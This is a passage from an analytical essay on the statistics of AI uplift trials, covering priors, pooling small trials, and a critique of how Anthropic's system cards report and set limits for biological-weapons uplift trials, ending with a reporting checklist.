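The usual objection is that the prior can decide the answer in a small trial, and it can here. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 has the same influence as an earlier trial, twice the size of the real one, that had 50 people per arm and found no effect. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior is equivalent to a trial with only eight people per arm. A developer could choose the narrow prior and report a 2% chance of a large effect, while a critic using the last prior in the table would report 45%.

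Researchers can answer this by reporting the results under several priors, including one a sceptic would accept and one a worried regulator would accept. Lakens likewise advises checking whether the result survives reasonable changes to the prior. If it does, the choice of prior doesn't matter, but otherwise readers can see that the trial is too small to settle the question. With 500 people per arm and the same estimate, the 2% and 45% would move closer together, to 5% and 18%. Researchers should also publish the priors before the trial.

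### Pooling several small trials

Combining several small trials may give a clearer answer than one alone. A meta-analysis averages their estimates, usually weighting each by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so that more precise trials count for more. Four trials with 25 people per arm provide the same precision as one trial with 100 per arm, and the smallest d detectable at 80% power falls from about 0.79 for one of these trials to about 0.40 for the four combined.

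Counting significant results is a poor substitute for meta-analysis. Suppose ten trials each have 25 people per arm and a true d of 0.3. On average, fewer than two will produce significant results, and someone who counts them will probably conclude that AI does not help. A meta-analysis of the same ten trials would have about 92% power.

To pool trials, researchers need an estimate and a standard error from each one, on a common scale. The trials must also address nearly the same question, and the researchers must find all of them, including unpublished ones. If only trials with significant results are available, pooling gives a precise but exaggerated estimate of the effect.

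The published uplift trials are hard to pool.

| Trial | Models | Participants | Task | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two from summer 2023, with safeguards | Teams of three researchers | A written plan, over seven weeks | Expert rating from 1 to 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, in two versions | Biologists with doctorates, and students | Five research tasks, in up to five hours | Several scores, including accuracy from 1 to 10 |
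| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | Ten employees with no laboratory experience | A three-day laboratory procedure | Completion |
| Hong and colleagues | Several from mid-2025 | 153 people, mostly undergraduates | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Completion of three core tasks |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Several | 57 biology novices | Written questions and long computer tasks | Accuracy |

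Even participants with the same label may differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* classed all its participants as biology novices, but some had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts for them, so they may have benefited more from the models than the novices in the laboratory trial.

*LLM Novice Uplift* reports an odds ratio of 4.16, while the laboratory trial's 1.42 is a risk ratio. The two measures are not interchangeable, so an average of them would not describe the effect on any real task.

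A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials. If the true effect has a standard deviation of τ across trials, and each of k trials has standard error s, the variance of the pooled average is (s² + τ²)/k. Suppose the four trials with 25 people per arm have a pooled d of 0.3 and τ is also 0.3. The 95% interval for the average effect runs from −0.10 to 0.70. The interval for the true effect in a new trial, with another model or task, runs from about −0.4 to 1.0. Both intervals are too narrow, because four trials cannot give a good estimate of τ.

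A pooled estimate for 2023 to 2025 may be of little use, because models have improved quickly and few people still use the systems tested. Researchers could estimate a trend over time instead, but the later trials also used different tasks and participants, and five trials are too few to separate these differences from the effect of newer models.

Pooling would work much better if researchers planned for it. Several teams could use the same tasks, rubric and entry requirements, and each could recruit its own control arm at the same time as its AI arm. They could then combine results for the same model and compare results between models. Sharing each participant's anonymised scores would let analysts put outcomes on a common scale and adjust for skill in the same way in every trial.

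## How AI developers and institutes measure and report uplift

AI developers publish the results of their uplift trials mainly in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has described human trials in successive cards since May 2025, so readers can follow how its measurements, limits and conclusions have changed. Most of these trials had about ten people per arm, so a two-sided test could reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

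Anthropic runs the trials under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until early 2026, the policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) with matching safeguards. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

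### The trials and their results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write an acquisition plan for a hypothetical attacker. The controls had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports a harder trial, in which biologists with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. The rubric lists 18 possible critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure, so fewer failures mean a better protocol. Anthropic repeated the trial for its *System Cards* (2026) on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a model it did not make generally available.

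| Trial | People with AI | Controls | Result | Anthropic's limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, written plan | 8–10 | 8–10 | 63% against 25%, or 2.53× | 2.8× acceptable, 5× a significant added risk | ASL-3 not ruled out |
| Sonnet 4, written plan | 8–10 | The same group | 42% against 25%, or 1.70× | As above | ASL-3 ruled out |
| Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 10 | 11 | 1.97×, 5.8 critical failures | Over 2×, or under 4.5 failures | CBRN-4 not crossed |
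| Opus 4.6, virology protocol | 10 | 6 | 6.6 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures | CBRN-4 not crossed |
| Opus 4.6, creative biology | 20 people in all | Included in the 20 | About 2× | A significant difference and some full successes | CBRN-4 not crossed |
| Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 | 6 | 4.3 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures | Safeguards applied regardless |
| Mythos Preview, threat scenario | 10 | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | One such plan | Higher threshold not crossed |

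The conclusions were also based on other evidence, including automated tests and expert red-teaming, in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from a model. The group sizes for the virology trials come from the Mythos Preview card because the two earlier cards don't include them.

None of the descriptions mentions random assignment or blind grading, and none gives a confidence interval in its text. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that participants produced significantly better protocols than the internet-only controls, but the text does not give the controls' average. OpenAI's GPT-4o card gives the pass rates from its human trial only in a chart.

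### From two averages to a ratio with an interval

For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic reports scores of 63% ± 13% with the model and 25% ± 13% without it, but does not define the ±. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error of the average. The last is very unlikely because, with nine people, a standard error of 13 points would mean a standard deviation of 39 points. With an average of 25%, that is possible only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or 100.

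The uncertainty of a ratio is easiest to calculate on the log scale. If m₁ and m₂ are the two averages and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors, then approximately

standard error of ln(m₁/m₂) = √((s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)²)

If the ± is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, each average would have a standard error of 13/√9, or 4.3 points, and the log ratio would have a standard error of 0.186. The log of 63/25 is 0.924, so its 95% interval would run from 0.56 to 1.29, which corresponds to a ratio between 1.7 and 3.6.

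The next table repeats the calculation for each meaning of the ±. Uplift is significantly below 2.8× at the 5% level only if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 2.8×.

| Meaning of ± | Opus 4, 95% interval | Opus 4, upper bound | Sonnet 4, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

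Under any of the three readings, the data cannot show that Opus 4 was below 2.8×. Its estimate of 2.53× was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 and released the model with the stronger safeguards. This was the right decision given how imprecise the estimate was. If the true ratio were 2.52 and the ± is a standard deviation, a trial would need about 175 people per arm to have 80% power to show that the ratio was below 2.8.

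The evidence for Sonnet 4 is better. If the ± is a standard deviation, the upper bound is well below the limit of 2.8. If the ± is half the width of a confidence interval, the upper bound is so close to the limit that a correction for the small sample could push it over. But Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the released model, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that difference. Anthropic expected further testing not to change its conclusion, which also rested on other tests.

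The trial does not clearly show that Opus 4 gives more uplift than its predecessor either. Anthropic puts the uplift from Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested in an earlier round, at 1.53× under the updated rubric. Even on the most favourable reading of the ±, Opus 4's uplift could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.8 times Sonnet 3.7's, assuming the Sonnet 3.7 trial had its own controls and was about as precise as Sonnet 4's.

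The control arm accounts for 86% of the variance of the log ratio, because an error of 4.3 points is 17% of the controls' average of 25% but only 7% of the Opus 4 group's average of 63%. Doubling the controls from 9 to 18 would narrow the interval for the ratio to between 1.9 and 3.3, while doubling the Opus 4 group would barely change it. When a trial reports a ratio and the control score is low, the control arm should therefore be larger than the AI arm. In the Mythos Preview trial, it was half the size.

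### A limit that no score could reach

The ratio limits are flawed because the control average caps the ratio, however many participants a trial has. With a control average of 25%, even perfect scores in the AI arm would give a ratio of only 4, so the 5× level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk was impossible to reach. Anthropic's alternative was "raw uplift ≥ 0.8". If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the AI arm would have had to average 105%. If it means an average score of 80% in the AI arm, a strong enough model could have reached it.

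The same problem makes a ratio limit stricter or looser depending on how well the controls do. In the Opus 4.5 trial, the AI arm averaged 66.8%, which was 1.97 times the control average and implies that the controls averaged about 34%. The 2× limit was therefore about 68%, one percentage point above the AI arm's average. If the controls had averaged 33%, the same AI-arm average would have exceeded the limit.

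No trial of this size can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.5. Showing that a true ratio of 1.97 was below 2 would take about 5,000 people per arm. Anthropic had described both limits in that trial as highly conservative signals of increasing capability, so crossing one would not have determined the safety level. But a reader who sees "1.97×" beside a limit of 2× could easily conclude that the model had passed, even though the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below the limit.

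The Opus 4.5 trial also shows why each trial needs its own controls. Participants had four days, twice as long as in the earlier trial of Opus 4. The average score with AI rose from 49.8% to 66.8%, but the reported ratios imply that the controls' average also rose, from about 27% to 34%. More than a third of the apparent improvement in the model therefore also appeared among people who didn't use it. Anthropic rightly calculated each ratio from the same trial's controls, and by that measure uplift rose only from 1.82× to 1.97×, although the gain in percentage points rose from 22 to 33.

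### How the virology limit changed

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered in advance that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal. By the Opus 4.6 trial, it had lowered this limit to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice, and it no longer listed the 2× criterion. The lower limit did not affect the conclusion about Opus 4.6, which averaged 6.6 failures, but Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the original criterion.

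Anthropic published the new limit two months before the Mythos Preview results, so it did not change the limit after seeing them. It chose 1.8 because it judged that this figure better represents the obstacles people face in carrying out a complex protocol. A simple calculation supports this. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, about 1 protocol in 180 would have no critical failures at an average of 4.5, compared with about 1 in 7 at an average of 1.8.

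A company could reasonably want a warning well before one biologist in seven can write such a protocol. The average number of critical failures is also an indirect measure of that share. If weak participants make most of the mistakes, a group that averages four failures may include several people who make none. A limit on the share of protocols without critical failures would be clearer. None of the 12 participants with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, which is consistent with a true share of up to about 22%. Anthropic emphasises that carrying out even a perfect protocol would still be difficult for experts.

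Some published figures also changed between cards. The average score with Opus 4.5 was 66.8% in that model's card and 61% in the Opus 4.6 card, and the figure for critical failures changed from 5.8 to 5.6. The later descriptions of the trial do not explain either change. If the controls' average stayed at 34%, the lower score would reduce Opus 4.5's uplift from 1.97× to about 1.8×.

### What twelve people can show

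Anthropic gives no standard deviation for the Mythos Preview trial, but other details in the card limit its range. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, the best had two, and all but two protocols had at least four. If these counts refer to the 12 people with Mythos Preview and are whole numbers, the standard deviation must be between about 1.0 and 2.5, and the standard error of the average is at most 0.73.

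The observed average is therefore at least 3.4 standard errors above the limit of 1.8, so even this small trial gives good evidence that the true average for such participants was above that limit. The trial cannot show whether it was also above the old limit of 4.5.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less certain. A difference of 2.3 failures between groups of 12 and 10 is significant in a two-sided test only if the typical standard deviation is below about 2.6. Anthropic claims only that the Mythos Preview group did better on average. The two groups also probably worked at different times, since Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 result before it opened the first version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use in late February 2026. The card does not include dates for the six controls' work.

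Chance could easily reverse the order of two models in trials this small. People with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than people with the older Opus 4.5, but they had three days instead of four. With a standard deviation of 2.5 and ten people in each group, the difference of one failure is smaller than its standard error of 1.1, so it is not evidence that the newer model was worse or that the shorter time mattered.

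Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, with extra tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the protocols that people wrote with its help. Such runs are much cheaper than human trials and could be used to track how models improve between trials. But they can't replace the control arm, and they would provide little evidence about laboratory work, where a person has to do what the model describes.

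### Ruling a capability out

Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" evaluations, which aim to show that a model falls below a threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, which aim to show that it has crossed one, so the burden of proof differs between them. It describes human uplift trials as typical rule-in evaluations, but it also used the Opus 4 trial's 2.8× limit to decide whether it could rule out ASL-3.

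A developer that rules out a capability whenever the observed average is on the safe side of the limit will sometimes pass a model that is beyond the limit. Suppose the limit is an average of 1.8 critical failures, with fewer failures indicating a more capable model, and people using a new model truly average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 2. In a trial with ten people, the observed average would still be above 1.8 about a third of the time, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had not reached the limit. Requiring the whole confidence interval to be above 1.8, as in an equivalence test, reduces that chance to 5% or less.

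Ruling out a capability is even easier when the rule requires several conditions to be met. In the creative biology trial of Opus 4.6, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Anthropic had registered that it would require both a significant difference between the arms and full success by at least some participants. The AI arm scored about twice as high as the controls, but graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

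Suppose the AI arm had ten people and one in ten such biologists could fully succeed with the model. There would be no full successes in 35% of such trials. If "some participants" means at least two, 74% of trials would fail to meet the rule, even if the difference in scores was certain to be significant. The rule could therefore miss a model that allowed one specialist in ten to succeed, and that rate may be high enough to matter.

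The same limitation applies to the trial in which ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to develop threat scenarios. No plan met the criterion, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave a similar task to five teams of three. No plan was free of critical gaps, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%.

A small sample can be enough when the threshold is very high. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. It would have treated a 4 from at least a third of them as a meaningful sign of the more serious capability, but nobody gave a 4. If a third of all such experts would give a 4, the chance that none of 12 would do so is under 1%. This is good evidence about expert opinion, but without a control arm, each expert has to guess what they would have achieved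 without the model.

### How the test changed in 2026

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and the Mythos Preview card was the first it published under the new rules. Anthropic still has to decide whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds, but these are no longer named after safety levels. It now puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk, including the effect of its safeguards. It publishes this judgement in regular Risk Reports. The limits in individual trials became "benchmarks of notable capability".

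The new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers significant help, for example to expert-backed teams with moderate resources, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

The virology trial's role changed when the thresholds were renamed. It was evidence about the higher threshold in the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cards, but is grouped with the evidence about known weapons in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1 and applied the corresponding safeguards anyway, so no plausible trial result would have changed that decision. The list of evaluations for Mythos 5 does not include the virology trial.

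Using safeguards without waiting for proof is sensible when the trials are so imprecise. The drawback is that the most important remaining question, whether a model has crossed CB-2, depends mainly on judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that under "a very literal reading" of the threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already give significant help, because they make relevant people more productive in general. It interprets the threshold as requiring a much larger change, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and says it will probably revise the wording.

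That interpretation is reasonable, since a threshold that every useful model crosses cannot guide decisions. But a trial can't test a threshold until someone translates it into a difference in scores or success rates. If the developer decides what the threshold means while assessing a model, readers cannot tell whether the model fell short or the developer changed the threshold. Anthropic also writes that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgements instead of easily interpreted results.

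Anthropic states that it measures uplift relative to tools available in 2023, but its controls used the internet of 2025 or 2026, which contains years of AI-written material and newer scientific papers. If this newer material helps the controls, the trial understates uplift relative to 2023. Researchers can't easily recreate the older internet, but they could report how often controls used AI summaries in search results.

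### Estimates without a control arm

Some of the most striking figures in the cards come from exercises that did not measure how people perform without AI. For Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked each team to design a defence against a crop disease. Three biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists, and every team had the model. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic calls this the strongest signal for CB-2 from any single evaluation and suggests that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

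Six teams are too few for that conclusion. If specialists and generalists were equally good, two or more generalist teams would rank above every specialist team 20% of the time on any one measure. The result is compatible with specialists having no advantage, but also with a moderate advantage hidden by chance. Because every team used the model, the exercise also does not show that specialists would have done better without it. Even a few teams without AI would have allowed a direct, if imprecise, comparison.

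Expert graders also estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams finished in 16 hours, which implies a speedup of about 36 times, assuming eight-hour days. The graders' estimates ranged from 40 to 95 days, but this range reflects only their disagreement and does not capture any error they shared. In METR's trial, software developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them by 19%. The graders here were judging other people's work on a much larger task, so their error could be greater. An error the size of the one in METR's trial could not explain a 36-fold saving, but the 36-fold figure is still an estimate based on the graders' judgement.

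Anthropic uses surveys to estimate how much its models speed up AI research. For Opus 4.5, 18 employees tried the model on their own work for more than two hours. Their median estimate was a 100% increase in productivity, and the mean was 220%. Anthropic had set a limit of 3× on the median. The median estimate, equivalent to 2×, was below that limit, but the mean, equivalent to 3.2×, would have been above it. The median is the better choice when a few people give very large estimates, but a result that depends so much on the choice of average is a weak basis for concluding that the model is below the limit.

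Most of the 18 respondents were among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, so they probably gained more than typical employees. The survey is therefore useful as an early warning, provided their beliefs are roughly right. It does not measure how fast AI research progresses, and Anthropic points out in the Mythos Preview card that doubling each person's productivity would not double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other inputs and extra effort brings diminishing returns.

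### Secrecy and speed

Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a full rubric for a dangerous task would show an attacker which steps matter and how people get them wrong. Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results private for this reason but shares its complete assessment with outside partners who test the models.

The security reason for keeping task details secret does not apply to the study design. Publishing the standard deviation of the scores, the number of controls, or whether graders knew who had used AI would not help anyone make a weapon. The cards already include average scores and numbers of critical failures, so adding an interval would reveal nothing more about the task. For the parts that must stay secret, an independent reviewer with access to the rubric and raw scores could check the analysis and publish a conclusion. Such reviewers should be free to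 disagree in public, since otherwise their access gives outsiders little assurance.

Reviewers who see only the published system cards can still assess how developers report. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses transparency and whether readers can verify the claims, not the models themselves. Comparisons like this can reveal changes in limits and methods that are hard to notice in a single card.

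The time a trial takes is a more serious obstacle than secrecy. The laboratory trial of 153 novices took a small team more than a year and ended in August 2025. By the time its results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the Mythos Preview card followed in April. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would release models far less often.

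Even short written uplift trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran the trials for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on earlier snapshots. It compared the snapshots' automated scores with those of the final models. This is a practical solution if those scores predict how much a model helps people, but Anthropic reports that models have reached top scores on many of the automated tests. Two models with near-perfect scores could still differ in how much they help people.

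Developers could ease the problem by jointly funding one large trial each year instead of tying large trials to individual releases. Between annual trials, they could test new models using the same design, with smaller samples and separate controls. The annual trial would provide a reliable estimate of the standard deviation and show which automated tests predict human performance.

### A reporting checklist

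*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 recommendations, which cover far more than a system card has room for. The short list below takes the primary outcome, the smallest detectable effect, baseline measures and correlation within teams from those guidelines. The other items on the list address gaps in the cards.

1. **Plan:** the primary outcome, the limit that would change the decision and the smallest detectable effect, with the date on which the researchers fixed them.
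2. **People:** the number in each arm, how researchers assigned them, their scores on any baseline measure, and how many left.
3. **Conditions:** when each arm worked, for how long, with which tools and which snapshot of the model.
4. **Grading:** who graded the work, whether they knew the arm, and how closely independent graders agreed.
5. **Results:** the average and standard deviation in every arm, including the controls, and a 95% interval for the difference or ratio. For teams, the number of teams and the correlation between members' scores.
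6. **Full successes:** the number in each arm who completed the task without a critical failure, with an upper bound if nobody did.
7. **Changes:** any new limit, rubric or corrected score since the previous trial, with the result under both the old and the new version.
8. **Decision:** what the developer would have done if the result had been on the other side of the limit.
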